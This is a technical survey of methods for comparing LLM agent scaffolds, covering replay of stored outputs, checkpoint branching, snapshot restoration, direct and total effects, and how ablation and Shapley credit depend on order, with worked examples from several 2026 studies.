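Admission rules decide which candidates to keep, but keeping more good candidates does not necessarily improve the final choice. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that two models each wrote, along with tests for them. Each model made four attempts at each of 32 tasks, and a repeat of the experiment used 32 other tasks. The original rule rejected some good programs only because their tests tried to import the solution from a separate file. Supplying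 that file raised the number of admitted programs for one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from 80 to 100 in the first set and from 83 to 98 in the second.

If the system returned the first admitted program for each task, the number of solved tasks stayed at 29 in both sets. In the first set, the extra programs all belonged to tasks where every admitted program was already correct. Usami and colleagues then replayed the selection in all 24 orders of the four attempts. In the second set, the looser rule solved one fewer task in four of the orders, because it had also admitted one faulty program. The replay required no new model calls and showed how much the result depended on the order of the attempts.

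The candidates can even be whole agents. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) replayed admission rules on 16 frozen pools of scaffold versions produced by automated improvement methods, without giving the rules access to the final evaluation results. The original rules kept the best version in 15 pools, while a stricter rule that also limited losses on individual tasks kept it in 6. But a rule that admits everything always keeps the best version, so the paper also divided the credit for keeping it by the number of versions kept. On this measure, the stricter rule did worse than the original rules for versions of the mini-swe-agent scaffold and better for versions of Codex. In a live search, each admitted version could also become the starting point for later ones, which a replay on a fixed pool cannot reproduce.

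### Checking a replay against complete runs

Anyone who replays stored outputs assumes that the complete system would have produced the same ones. Li and colleagues tested this assumption for a rule that skips the helper's message when the receiver is already confident. They had stored the receiver's answer to each question with and without the message, so they could calculate the rule's accuracy by taking whichever stored answer the rule selected. They then ran the complete system live on panels of 128 questions.

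The live answers matched the stored ones. In a three-agent version, the live run reproduced both answers on all 256 requests, the first helper's messages on all 256, and the second helper's messages on all 205 requests that used it. This check could be exact because the models used greedy decoding, ran on the researchers' own hardware, and handled one request at a time. With a hosted model, a researcher would have to compare success rates instead, as when checking stored outputs against fresh ones.

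Running times were harder to predict from stored parts. For four versions of the skipping rule, Li and colleagues predicted the time saved by adding up the recorded times of the separate steps, then compared it with the measured saving. When the helper sent text messages, the predictions were within 3% of the measured savings of 517 and 718 milliseconds per question. When it passed on its internal computation instead, the savings were much smaller, and one prediction was 28 milliseconds when the measured saving was 37.

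The answers also matched only under the conditions tested. When Li and colleagues processed requests in batches of 8 or 32 instead of singly, the rule's skipping decision changed for 1 to 6 questions per setting, and its final answer changed for up to 9. They advise calibrating the rule at the batch size the deployed system will use.

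## Multi-step agents: shared beginnings and divergence

Unlike the decision rules above, most scaffold changes feed something back to the model, so the arms can share outputs only at the beginning of a run. Sharing these outputs reduces noise only if they affect how the runs end.

### A six-call run

Consider a longer version of the leap-year task with two arms. After each edit, the plain arm adds only a notice to the prompt that the file has changed. The testing arm also runs the project's tests and adds the result. The plain arm runs first and fills the cache.

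| Call | The model's output | Testing arm's request, compared with the plain arm's | Source of the testing arm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search command | Identical | Cache |
| 2 | First edit | Identical | Cache |
| 3 | Review of the edit | Adds the test result | Live call |
| 4 | Second edit | Still contains the test result | Live call |
| 5 | Command to reread the file | Contains both test results | Live call |
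| 6 | Completion signal | Contains both test results | Live call |

The divergence point is the first step at which two arms send the model different requests, here call 3. Even if the model wrote the same review in both arms, the test result would stay in the testing arm's history, so calls 4 to 6 would also miss the cache. Requests can match again only if the difference is no longer in the prompt, for example when a scaffold sends a reviewer only the finished file.

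From call 3 onwards, the two arms draw their outputs independently. Their results can still be correlated, but only through the state $S$ that they shared at the divergence point. For a fixed task, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[A \mid S],\, E[B \mid S]\big)$$

Suppose half of all first edits are nearly right and the other half are in the wrong place. The plain arm succeeds 80% of the time after a good first edit and 40% after a bad one, while the testing arm succeeds 90% and 50% of the time. Their overall success rates are therefore 60% and 70%. Each arm's success rate is 20 points above its average after a good edit and 20 points below after a bad one, so the covariance is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Sharing the first two calls lowers the variance of the difference from 0.45 to 0.37, which makes the standard error only 9% smaller.

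### What the hit rate leaves out

The benefit depends on how much the first edit affects the outcome. In each row of the table, the testing arm gets two of its six outputs from the cache, and the overall success rates are still 60% and 70%.

| Influence of the first edit | Plain arm's success after a good / bad edit | Testing arm's success after a good / bad edit | Correlation | Variance of the difference |
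|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% / 60% | 70% / 70% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Moderate | 80% / 40% | 90% / 50% | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Strong | 100% / 20% | 100% / 40% | 0.53 | 0.21 |

A much higher hit rate would not guarantee a more precise comparison. Suppose two arms share the first 45 calls of a 50-call run, but the model spends those calls reading files it would have read in any run. The hit rate is 90%, yet the shared calls do not affect which arm succeeds, and the comparison is as noisy as one with independent outputs. The hit rate mainly shows how much money the cache saved. To judge precision, a researcher has to measure how much the difference between the arms varies from task to task.

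Runs can diverge quickly after a single change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the model again. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the pages they reached shared about half their vocabulary. This test forced the first action to change, so a small change of wording might take longer to make runs diverge.

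### Replaying until the first difference

There are three ways to reuse a recorded run in a comparison, and each measures something different. The first, which the output cache uses, is to replay stored outputs while the requests match and then call the model. This estimates the scaffold's average effect on whole tasks.

Some debugging tools do the same with a single recorded run. In the Replay Mode of *Repair or Resample?* (2026), the program returns recorded model and tool results as long as each call matches the record, then switches to live calls at a step the developer chooses. A mismatch before that step ends the replay. *StateGuard* (2026), which uses replay to create training data, discards any branch that departs from the record before the planned change. In both methods, every output after the change is newly sampled.

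Sampling new outputs can by itself make a useless change look effective. Suppose a developer collects 100 failed runs of the leap-year task, adds a useless instruction after the second call and continues each run with new model outputs. If the first two calls had no influence on the outcome, about 60 of the runs would succeed, because that is the agent's ordinary success rate. *ReplayRCA* (2026) corrects for this with a placebo, which restores the same step, repeats the agent's original action and continues with new outputs. The estimated effect is the success rate after the change minus the success rate after the placebo.

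### Branching from a checkpoint

In the second procedure, the researcher saves a checkpoint, which is the complete state of a run at one moment, and restores it several times for each arm. In the six-call example, three continuations per arm from a checkpoint just before call 3 would take 26 calls, two shared and 24 live. Three complete runs per arm would take 36 calls without a cache.

Branching concentrates the budget on the part of the run where the arms differ, but the result applies only to the saved state. If the first edit in the checkpoint is correct, 30 continuations per arm might show with high precision that running the tests makes no difference. They would not show the effect of running the tests after a faulty edit, so a researcher also needs checkpoints from many tasks.

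### Forcing old outputs into new prompts

The third procedure feeds the recorded outputs to the new arm in their original order, even after its prompts no longer match the recorded ones. The scaffold's result can then depend on replies that the model would not have given to those prompts.

Suppose the model's first edit in the recorded run was faulty, the scaffold showed it the full test error (February 2000 should have 29 days), and its second edit was correct. A developer now wants to save tokens by shortening the error to "1 test failed". Under forced replay, the new arm receives the same correct edit and passes. In live runs, the model might write a correct second edit 80% of the time after the full error but only 30% of the time after the short one. Forced replay would then show token savings with no loss of accuracy, when the true loss is 50 percentage points.

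Reusing recorded outputs can also underrate an arm. If an arm adds a helpful message, the comparison misses the benefit because the outputs were recorded without that message. Recorded commands may not make sense in the new arm, for instance if they open a file that the arm never created.

Forced replay is harmless when no difference between the arms affects the model's input. The decision rules in the previous section meet this condition, as does a final check that accepts or rejects an answer without asking for another. A developer can also test a 30-step limit by cutting recorded 60-step runs at step 30, if the prompts never mentioned the limit. Testing a limit above 60 steps would require live calls for the extra steps.

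### What a checkpoint has to restore

Copying the conversation is not enough to restart an agent, because its next tool result also depends on things outside the prompt.

| Part of the state | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Files and installed software | The second branch starts with the first branch's edits already in place |
| Tool and process state | A browser has logged out, or a command runs in the wrong folder |
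| Position in the random-number stream | Simulated faults affect different tool calls |
| Clock | A login expires in the branch that runs later |
| Remaining budget | One arm gets more steps than the other |
| External services | The first branch has already cancelled the order that the second should cancel |

The agent's history also has to match the state of its environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn against repairing an error in the history while leaving the damage in the environment. For example, the model would read that an edit had succeeded when the file on disk was still broken, which might never happen in a real run.

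Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show that a snapshot can easily leave out part of an environment's state. They tested 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tools failed at random and a fixed program, instead of a model, chose the actions. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number stream. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original run.

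Comparing restored copies only with one another would therefore have missed the fault. Comparing final grades would also have missed it, because the program retried failed calls and so the grades were the same in every case. The experiment does not show how much such mismatches would affect a model's choices.

Another way to restore a state is to repeat the actions that led to it. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) does this for coding agents by passing saved responses through the usual parser and tools, which rebuilds the code and the history without a snapshot. *ReplayRCA* also checks that every repeated action returns the same result, byte for byte, before it introduces a change. Repeating actions restores the state only if the environment is deterministic.

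Checking only the actions is a weaker test. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studies scaffolds that replace a long history with a shorter text. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the researchers rebuilt the state at 590 such replacements and ran three to five continuations per arm. They verified that they had repeated the recorded steps, but did not measure whether those steps led to the same state.

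External services are the hardest part to restore, because reverting to a snapshot doesn't undo actions such as sending an email. A researcher can replace the service with a simulated one that can be reset, or exclude tasks with irreversible actions. If those tasks are excluded, the conclusion applies only to the remaining ones.

### When branches estimate the intended effect

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, set out the conditions under which branching gives the right answer on average. They train a search agent by returning to one of its decisions, running both the action it took and an alternative, and letting the same frozen model finish both branches. For a visible history $h$, an action $a$ and a final score $Y$, the quantity they want is

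$$\Delta(h,a) = E[Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a)] - E[Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a^0)]$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the agent actually carries out the action, and $a^0$ is an alternative drawn at random. The difference between the two branches' scores has this expected value under the following conditions:

- The snapshot restores all hidden state that affects later results, including tool counters, the version of the search index and the state of the random-number generators.
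- The choice of alternative uses only information from before the decision. It cannot depend on the action taken or on how either branch ended.
- Each branch has the same distribution of continuations as it would have alone. The branches may share random numbers with each other, but not with the draw that produced the original action.
- The model that finishes the branches stays the same.

The argument relies on the agent seeing only $h$. Its choice of action then gives no extra information about the hidden state, so both branches can fairly start from the same one. In a scaffold comparison, the second condition corresponds to choosing checkpoints by a rule that ignores what happens later. Keeping only the checkpoints from which the new scaffold succeeded would guarantee a result that favors it.

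Meng and colleagues also bound the error when the conditions hold only approximately. If imperfect restoration changes the distribution of each branch by a total variation distance of at most $\delta$, the estimated difference is off by at most $2\delta$. A change in the model can do more damage because it acts at every later step. If the probabilities of its actions shift by at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $L$ remaining decisions, its expected score can change by up to

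$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^L$$

With a 1% shift and 20 decisions left, that is 18 percentage points in the worst case.

Meng and colleagues tested restoration 20,480 times on one set of questions and 19,456 times on another, and found no mismatches in the saved fields or in the next tool result. The failure rate is therefore below about 0.015%, with 95% confidence. But the agent used a deterministic search service on local data, and they caution that live services would need isolation or a reproducible substitute.

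Their measurements also show that estimates from a single checkpoint are noisy. With 4,096 pairs of branches at one decision, the typical standard error was about 0.007 on a score from 0 to 1. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.44 per pair, so three pairs would give a standard error of about 0.25. A few continuations per checkpoint can therefore be informative only when a study averages over many checkpoints.

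### One simulation, two ways to deliver the report

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints to isolate the effect of how a scaffold shows the model a long tool result. Their agents answered multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a deterministic simulator of water chemistry. One version of the scaffold pasted the simulator's report into the prompt. The other saved the report to a file and gave the model a table of contents so it could choose which sections to read.

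In their complete runs, the two versions also described the simulator tool differently in the system prompt. They therefore diverged at the first call, and an exact output cache would have had no hits. For the checkpoint experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave both versions the same system prompt and changed only the pending tool result.

The checkpoints came from a recorded GPT-5.2 run on 137 questions with numerical answers. Zhang and colleagues placed each checkpoint at the first successful simulation for a question, before the result reached the model. Six questions had no successful simulation, which left 131. The choice of checkpoint did not depend on whether the simulation was correct or on the agent's eventual answer.

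They rebuilt each workspace by repeating the recorded file writes and simulator calls, including those that failed. They then used hashes to confirm that both arms had the same files. For 115 questions, the new report matched the recorded one apart from details such as file paths and timings. The other 16 records contained only the beginning and end of a long report, so those reports could not be compared in full.

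Agents in both arms then had the same reading tools and the same number of turns left. They could read files and submit an answer but could not run another simulation. Zhang and colleagues ran three continuations per question in each arm, 786 in total. They shuffled the order of the questions and of the arms, and ran both continuations in each pair one after the other.

| Repeat | Correct with the report in the prompt | Correct with the table of contents | Difference |
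|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 131 | 81 of 131 | −8.4 points |
| 2 | 93 of 131 | 79 of 131 | −10.7 points |
| 3 | 95 of 131 | 83 of 131 | −9.2 points |
| All | 280 of 393 (71.2%) | 243 of 393 (61.8%) | −9.4 points |

The three repeats of a question share a checkpoint, so they are not independent. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a task-level bootstrap. They drew 131 questions at random with replacement, kept all three repeats of each, recalculated the average difference, and did this 50,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from −14.5 to −4.6 points. Several questions also described the same chemical system, but resampling the 19 systems instead gave a similar interval, from −13.9 to −5.2 points.

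The researchers looked at the first repeat before running the other two, which can bias a study if they continue only when the early result is promising. The later two showed slightly larger losses, so the result does not depend on chance in the first repeat.

Both arms had the same simulation, so an error in it cannot explain the loss. On the 84 questions where the saved report contained the correct value, accuracy was 93.7% with the report in the prompt and 83.7% with the table of contents. Logs of the complete runs show a possible reason. With the table of contents, GPT-5.2 often did not open the report and instead read a second output file that it had requested itself. The values in that file had more digits, and the model tended to truncate them instead of rounding. In one example, GPT-5.1 turned 2.75065 into 2.750 when the correct option was 2.751.

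### Deleting documents from a search

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used replay to find out which documents a search agent needs. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, answered 1,000 questions that require facts from more than one article. For each document the agent had read, they reused the recorded run up to that point, deleted the document and ran the rest live at temperature zero. This gave 23,322 comparisons with the original runs.

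A single score combined the changes in answer quality, in the quality of the next search and in the number of turns. By this measure, 35.7% of the documents helped the agent even though they did not help a separate model answer the question on its own. For example, one passage names a governor but not the party the question asks about. The agent needs the name for its next search.

The example is convincing, but the percentage is less so because the study has no control condition. It compares each new run with one recorded run, and repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this noise and expect it to average out over so many comparisons. That would happen with a mean, but not with a count of harmful deletions. Suppose no deletion mattered, but 60% of the new runs changed by chance, half for the better and half for the worse. The study would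 still count 30% of deletions as harmful.

The median change was zero on all three measures, and average answer quality was very slightly higher after a deletion. Rerunning the same steps with nothing deleted would show how many of the changes are noise. The study's correlation of −0.026 between a document's effect on the agent and its usefulness to the separate model needs the same check, because noise pulls correlations towards zero.

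### Learning when a scaffold should step in

In *CHILL-Harness*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026) use checkpoints to train a scaffold. At each step, the scaffold can let the agent carry out its plan or replace that plan with an alternative, such as checking a result or recovering from a repeated action. To estimate which choice is better, they restore a saved state and run each as a separate branch. Both branches then follow the same rules, with the same model, tools, time horizon and grader.

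The snapshot includes the agent's context and memory, its tools and environment, and any unfinished work. Fu and colleagues exclude a pair if they cannot restore the state or keep the branches separate. They fix the exclusion rules before seeing the outcomes because they could otherwise drop the pairs in which the alternative did badly.

Under these conditions, the average difference between the branches is an unbiased estimate of the true effect. For scores between 0 and 1 and a single alternative, the mathematical guarantee requires 738 pairs at one checkpoint to estimate that effect within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The method avoids needing that many pairs per checkpoint by training a predictor on checkpoints from many runs.

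The final tests used complete live runs with no replay. CHILL-Harness solved 71.3% of tasks on GAIA, a benchmark for research assistants, compared with 70.2% for the best competing scaffold. It solved 65.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 65.4%, and 56.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, compared with 57.4%. Differences this small could easily be noise. The difference in token use is clearer. On each benchmark, CHILL-Harness used 13% to 28% fewer tokens than the competitor that used the fewest. These results support the finished scaffold, but they do not show whether the effects estimated at individual checkpoints were accurate.

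### From checkpoints to whole tasks

An effect measured at checkpoints can differ from the effect on whole tasks for several reasons. The simplest is that many runs may never reach a checkpoint. If a retry rule adds 25 percentage points after a failed test, and only 40% of runs fail a test, the rule adds 10 points overall.

A checkpoint can also come too late to include part of the effect. In the complete runs by Zhang and colleagues, the table of contents lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 7.9 points, close to the checkpoint result of 9.4. For GPT-5.4, the overall difference was almost exactly zero. The logs show that this model also lost about 10 points on the numerical questions by not reading or not using correct results. But its simulations produced the correct value more often with the table of contents, which added about 4 points. A checkpoint after the first simulation would have given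 both arms the same simulation and missed at least part of that gain.

The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that most replacements of an agent's history caused only mild trouble, while a small number caused severe failures. If 5% of checkpoints accounted for all the severe failures, a random sample of 20 would include none of those checkpoints 36% of the time. Choosing only the most dramatic cases would make the average effect look far too large.

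Finally, a checkpoint experiment may apply a change once, whereas a deployed scaffold applies it throughout the run. When Fu and colleagues had CHILL-Harness use its most extensive planning whenever possible, instead of only when its predictor recommended it, success on GAIA fell from 71.3% to 27.7%. Extra planning that helps at a few well-chosen steps can evidently reduce success greatly when used at every opportunity.

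## Which differences can be attributed to execution structure

A scaffold can raise an agent's score by using the model's outputs better or by getting the model to produce better outputs. A change in execution structure often does both by altering later prompts. A researcher has to choose an estimand, the exact quantity the comparison should estimate, before crediting a gain to the structure.

### Direct and total effects

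Let $Y(h; O)$ be the score when scaffold $h$ works through a set of model outputs $O$. Let $O_A$ contain the outputs that the model gives for arm $A$'s prompts, including further draws that $A$ never uses, and let $O_B$ contain the same for arm $B$. The direct effect of switching from $A$ to $B$ comes from handling the same outputs differently:

$$E[Y(B; O_A)] - E[Y(A; O_A)]$$

The total effect also includes the new outputs that result from $B$'s changed prompts:

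$$E[Y(B; O_B)] - E[Y(A; O_A)]$$

On the leap-year task, a reliable test and a second attempt at the same prompt raised the success rate from 60% to 84%, so the direct effect of the retry is 24 percentage points. Suppose the scaffold also adds the test's error message to the second prompt, and the model then gets the edit right 80% of the time. The success rate becomes $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.92$, a total effect of 32 points, of which 8 come from the new text.

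A frozen pool estimates the direct effect. An output cache that calls the model on every miss estimates the total effect, however many outputs the arms share, because sharing changes only the noise in the estimate. The two effects are equal when no difference between the arms reaches the model's input. When the prompts do differ, $Y(B; O_A)$ is the result of a forced replay, in which B runs on A's outputs.

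The table applies this to the scaffold's three procedures, $C$ (building prompts), $U$ (acting and updating the state) and $T$ (stopping).

| Change | Procedure | Outputs the arms can share | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished candidates | $U$ | All candidates | Equal to the total effect |
| Accepting or withholding a finished answer | $U$ | All | Equal to the total effect |
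| Step limit of 30 or 60, not mentioned in the prompt | $T$ | All up to step 30 | Equal to the total effect |
| Retry with an error message | $U$, then the prompts from $C$ | All up to the first failed test | Part of the total effect |
| New system prompt | $C$ | None | Zero |

Small details can move a change to another row. If the prompt includes the number of steps remaining, arms with different step limits send different requests from the first call, so they share no cached outputs.

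*EvoX* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides its scaffold in a similar way. The scaffold's model-facing guidance enters the prompt before the model writes anything, so it belongs to $C$. Its runtime control is ordinary code that reads the finished output, corrects malformed tool calls and stops runs that keep repeating an error, so it belongs to $U$ and $T$. But runtime control can also change later prompts. If one scaffold repairs a malformed command and another rejects it, later prompts will include a tool result in the first scaffold and an error message in the second.

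A check at the very end of a run avoids this problem. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested one in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, using simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer. After the agent finished, a model read the end of the conversation and could withhold the result. The false-pass rate, the share of runs in which the system accepted a wrong result, was 58.3% in runs without the check and 21.0% in separate runs with it.

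Because the check could not affect the agent's work, Zhang and colleagues could also recalculate the second rate as if the check had rejected nothing, which gave 57.2%. The direct effect of the rejections is therefore 36.2 points. The other 1.1 points come from differences between the two sets of runs and cannot be an effect of the check. With about 230 runs in each set, that part of the gap has a standard error of about 4.6 points even if the runs are independent, so it could easily have been much larger.

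### Shared outputs do not remove the model's capability

Shared outputs remove differences in luck when both scaffolds make the same request, but they don't separate the effect of the scaffold's rules from the model's capability. Both scaffolds use the same model, so neither has the advantage of a better one, but this would also be true with independent outputs.

How much a rule helps still depends on the model's errors. If a model solves every task with probability $p$, a reliable test and one retry raise its success rate by $p(1-p)$. That is 9 percentage points for a model at 10%, 25 at 50% and less than 5 at 95%. Frozen pools from these three models would therefore yield precise but different estimates of a retry's benefit.

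Two models with the same average score can gain different amounts from the retry. A model that has a 60% chance of solving each task gains 24 points. A model that always solves 60% of the tasks and always fails the others gains nothing.

The effect of checking also depends on the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that self-verification should help a model that is often confidently wrong more than a cautious one. *Gamma* (2026), a study of robots that must remember earlier events, reports that the same checks added 25.1 points with a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 14.8 with a 9-billion-parameter one. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, found that adding self-reflection to tool use lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but raised that of a 70-billion-parameter one.

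*IFCMemoryBench* (2026) comes closer to a direct test of the claim, although it shares stored memories instead of complete outputs. Its agents answer questions about building designs using several memory systems. One set of models wrote the memories, and the researchers then kept them word for word and changed only the model that searched and used them. Mem0 performed best with Grok-4.3, while a file-based system performed best with Gemini-3.5-Flash. Gemini searched the memory several times more often than Grok, so the better system depended on how the model used it.

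In symbols, let the expected score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ be

$$\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the model's average advantage, $\beta_h$ the scaffold's, and $\gamma_{mh}$ whatever is particular to the pair. Comparing scaffolds $A$ and $B$ with the same model cancels $\mu$ and $\alpha_m$ and leaves

$$(\beta_B - \beta_A) + (\gamma_{mB} - \gamma_{mA})$$

A comparison with one model can estimate only this sum. More shared outputs can make the estimate more precise, but they cannot show how much of the gain would carry over to another model.

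### The Graph Harness protocol

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes an experiment to measure how much each of several features of execution structure contributes to an agent's gains, but reports no results.

In Wei's Graph Harness, a planner first lays out a graph of steps and their dependencies, whereas in a plain loop the model picks one action at a time. The program can then run every step whose dependencies are complete, in parallel where possible. If a step fails, the program retries it, then changes its configuration (a local patch), and requests a new plan only if both fail.

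| Group | Steps run | Plan | Recovery from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0, advanced loop | One at a time | Planning prompt and reflection | Replans within the loop |
| G1, naive loop | One at a time | None | Continues from the history |
| G2, planner loop | One at a time | Written before the run | Continues or replans |
| G3, structured loop | One at a time | The scaffold enforces its steps | Handled by the enforcing layer |
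| G4, basic graph | Several at once | Fixed graph | Retry |
| G5, graph with patches | Several at once | Fixed graph | Retry, then local patch |
| G6, full Graph Harness | Several at once | Fixed graph, replaceable by a new version | Retry, then patch, then new plan |

All groups would have the same model, tools, time limit and token budget. With 50 tasks and ten runs per task, the experiment would need 3,500 runs. Wei attributes each difference between neighbouring groups to one feature. For example, G2 minus G1 is the gain from planning, and G4 minus G3 is the gain from the graph.

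Most adjacent scaffolds differ in more than one way. G1 lacks G0's planning prompt, reflection and replanning. G2 adds a planner to G1 and also allows replanning. G3 enforces the plan's steps and changes the recovery method. G4 changes the scheduler, the form of the plan and the recovery rule. Wei also describes G4 inconsistently, limiting its recovery to retries in the summary table but calling it unbounded in the text. If the table is right, G5 adds only local patches to G4. G6 adds only the new plan to G5.

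Wei would also take a lower score for G1 than for G0 as evidence that structure, not richer prompting, explains the improvements in later groups. But that result would show only that the loop does worse without the features G1 lacks.

The graph gain needs the most correction. Wei intends it to measure the effect of running several steps at once, but G4 also differs from G3 in other ways, such as shorter prompts and a different recovery rule. A cleaner comparison would run the same graph twice, with one arm limited to a single step at a time. If each step's prompt contained only the results that the step depends on, both arms would send the same requests and could share every output. They would then succeed on the same tasks, unless one ran out of time or parallel tools interfered with each other. Running steps in parallel would save time. In Wei's example of a bug fix, the loop takes 11 turns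 and the graph takes 6 rounds. If G4 solved many more tasks than G3, the other differences would be the likelier causes.

Shared outputs would also suit the last three groups. G4, G5 and G6 could all start from one stored plan and stay identical until a step failed and a retry did not fix it. Wei's protocol instead relies on repeated runs with different seeds.

The five gains from G1 to G6 always add up to the difference between those two groups because the scores in between cancel. They would do so even if some gains didn't come from the features they are named after. Wei acknowledges that a good plan may benefit more from a graph than a poor plan does. The graph gain would then include an interaction between planning and structure.

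### Credit depends on the order

Suppose a developer tests a scaffold with and without each of two features and gets these scores:

| | No graph | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| No planning | 40 | 44 |
| Planning | 46 | 58 |

The two features together add 18 points. If the developer adds planning first, planning gets credit for 6 points and the graph for 12. If the graph comes first, it gets 4 and planning gets 14. The interaction is the amount by which the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains:

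$$58 - 46 - 44 + 40 = 8$$

These 8 points count toward whichever feature is added second. Wei's protocol adds planning first and the graph second, so in this example they would count toward the graph.

An ablation removes one component from the full system, so summing the ablation results for planning and the graph counts their interaction twice. Removing planning lowers the score by 14 points and removing the graph lowers it by 12, for an apparent total of 26. Adding each feature separately to the bare scaffold leaves the interaction out and gives a total of 10. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accordingly treats an ablation result as conditional on the starting configuration.

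One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. This gives each feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. For $n$ features and a score $f(S)$ for each combination $S$, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all combinations that do not include $i$. In the example, planning gets $(6+14)/2 = 10$ points and the graph gets $(4+12)/2 = 8$. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies the method to an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules.

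The average splits the interaction equally by convention and may not be useful in practice. A developer can expect the graph to add 12 points if their scaffold already has planning and 4 if it doesn't, so the average of 8 is wrong in both cases. Reporting all four scores is therefore more useful than reporting two Shapley values.

Interactions are also harder to measure than simple gains because they combine four noisy scores instead of two. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, a gain has a standard error of 2.8 points and an interaction has a standard error of 4. An interaction of 8 points would then be two standard errors from zero. Graph Harness is also harder to test because its scheduler needs a plan, so a version with a graph but no planning may not exist. A researcher could substitute a version that uses one generic graph for every task, or vary the quality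 of the plan, as Wei suggests.

Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 100 questions that require facts from several articles. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for its overlap with the correct answer. Adding reflection to tool use alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212, but adding it to tool use with structured reasoning raised the score from 0.217 to 0.271. A developer who started with tool use could therefore conclude that reflection is harmful or helpful, depending on whether they added it before or after structured reasoning.

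But much of that reversal was probably noise. When Liu repeated these combinations with ten seeds, reflection lowered the average score by 0.040 in the first case and raised it by 0.005 in the second. The interaction fell from 0.126 to 0.045. The Shapley values may also be noisy, because they use all 32 combinations and Liu repeated only 16 of them with ten seeds. Tool use had by far the largest value, at 0.177, while planning had a small negative one of −0.029.

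Liu also found that a statistical model with one fixed effect per component predicted left-out combinations better than one that added an interaction for every pair. This is weak evidence against interactions, because the interaction model had 16 parameters fitted to only 32 averages, and the large effect of tool use probably accounts for most of the simpler model's success.

### Standard prompts or scaffolds as released

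A researcher comparing complete scaffolds has to decide how much of each one to standardise. Zhang and colleagues built an evaluation framework called Contrast to compare EvoX with five other scaffolds. It sorts the conditions of a run into three classes:

| Class | Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Follows a rule set in advance | Reasoning settings suited to the model, output limits, network access |
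| Shared | Has the same value for every scaffold in a comparison | Model, provider, time and cost budget |
| Native | Stays as the scaffold's developers made it, and the framework records it | System prompt, tools, context management, recovery from errors |

Two scaffolds can send different settings to a provider even when their configuration files specify the same model. Contrast therefore routes supported model calls through a common gateway, enforces the locked and shared settings there, and inspects the requests that leave it.

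The framework keeps native prompts because standardising them could remove the behaviour under study. A scaffold's prompt may contain instructions for using its editing tool or responding to its error messages. If a researcher replaced it with a generic prompt, the scaffold might do badly for reasons that no user would encounter. But native prompts usually differ from the first call onward, so the arms can't share any outputs, and the result is the total effect of everything in the scaffold. This comparison can help a user decide which scaffold to install, but it can't show whether execution structure or prompt wording made the difference.

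*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* gives a general rule for this choice: researchers first declare a candidate boundary, which separates the parts of the system being compared from the surrounding conditions. Anything outside the boundary must be the same for all candidates, equivalent in meaning, or varied on purpose. For example, the prompt may differ when the candidate is the complete scaffold, because it lies inside the boundary, but when the candidate is a retry rule, the prompt lies outside and should stay the same until the rule changes it.

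A researcher who wants both answers could run each scaffold with its own prompt and with the other's. This gives four scores, from which they can calculate the effects of prompt and structure and their interaction, as in the planning example. The method works only if each prompt makes sense in the other scaffold, so a prompt that describes a tool the other scaffold lacks would need rewriting first.

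The rules for discarding runs also affect how the scaffolds compare. Contrast excludes a run when the evaluation system was at fault but scores the agent's own failures as zero. It then compares the scaffolds only on the 691 of 792 task and model combinations for which all six have a valid score. If a scaffold's unusual behaviour triggered some of the apparent system faults, excluding those runs would hide a real weakness in that scaffold.

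### Credit for information, checks and pairings

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* separates the content of a plan from the structure around it. In one arm, the agent received a plan that a person had written for the task beforehand. In the other, it received shuffled words from the retailer's policy, with the same word count and label. Zhang and colleagues compared 265 matched pairs of runs, covering 23 tasks and four models. The real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4.

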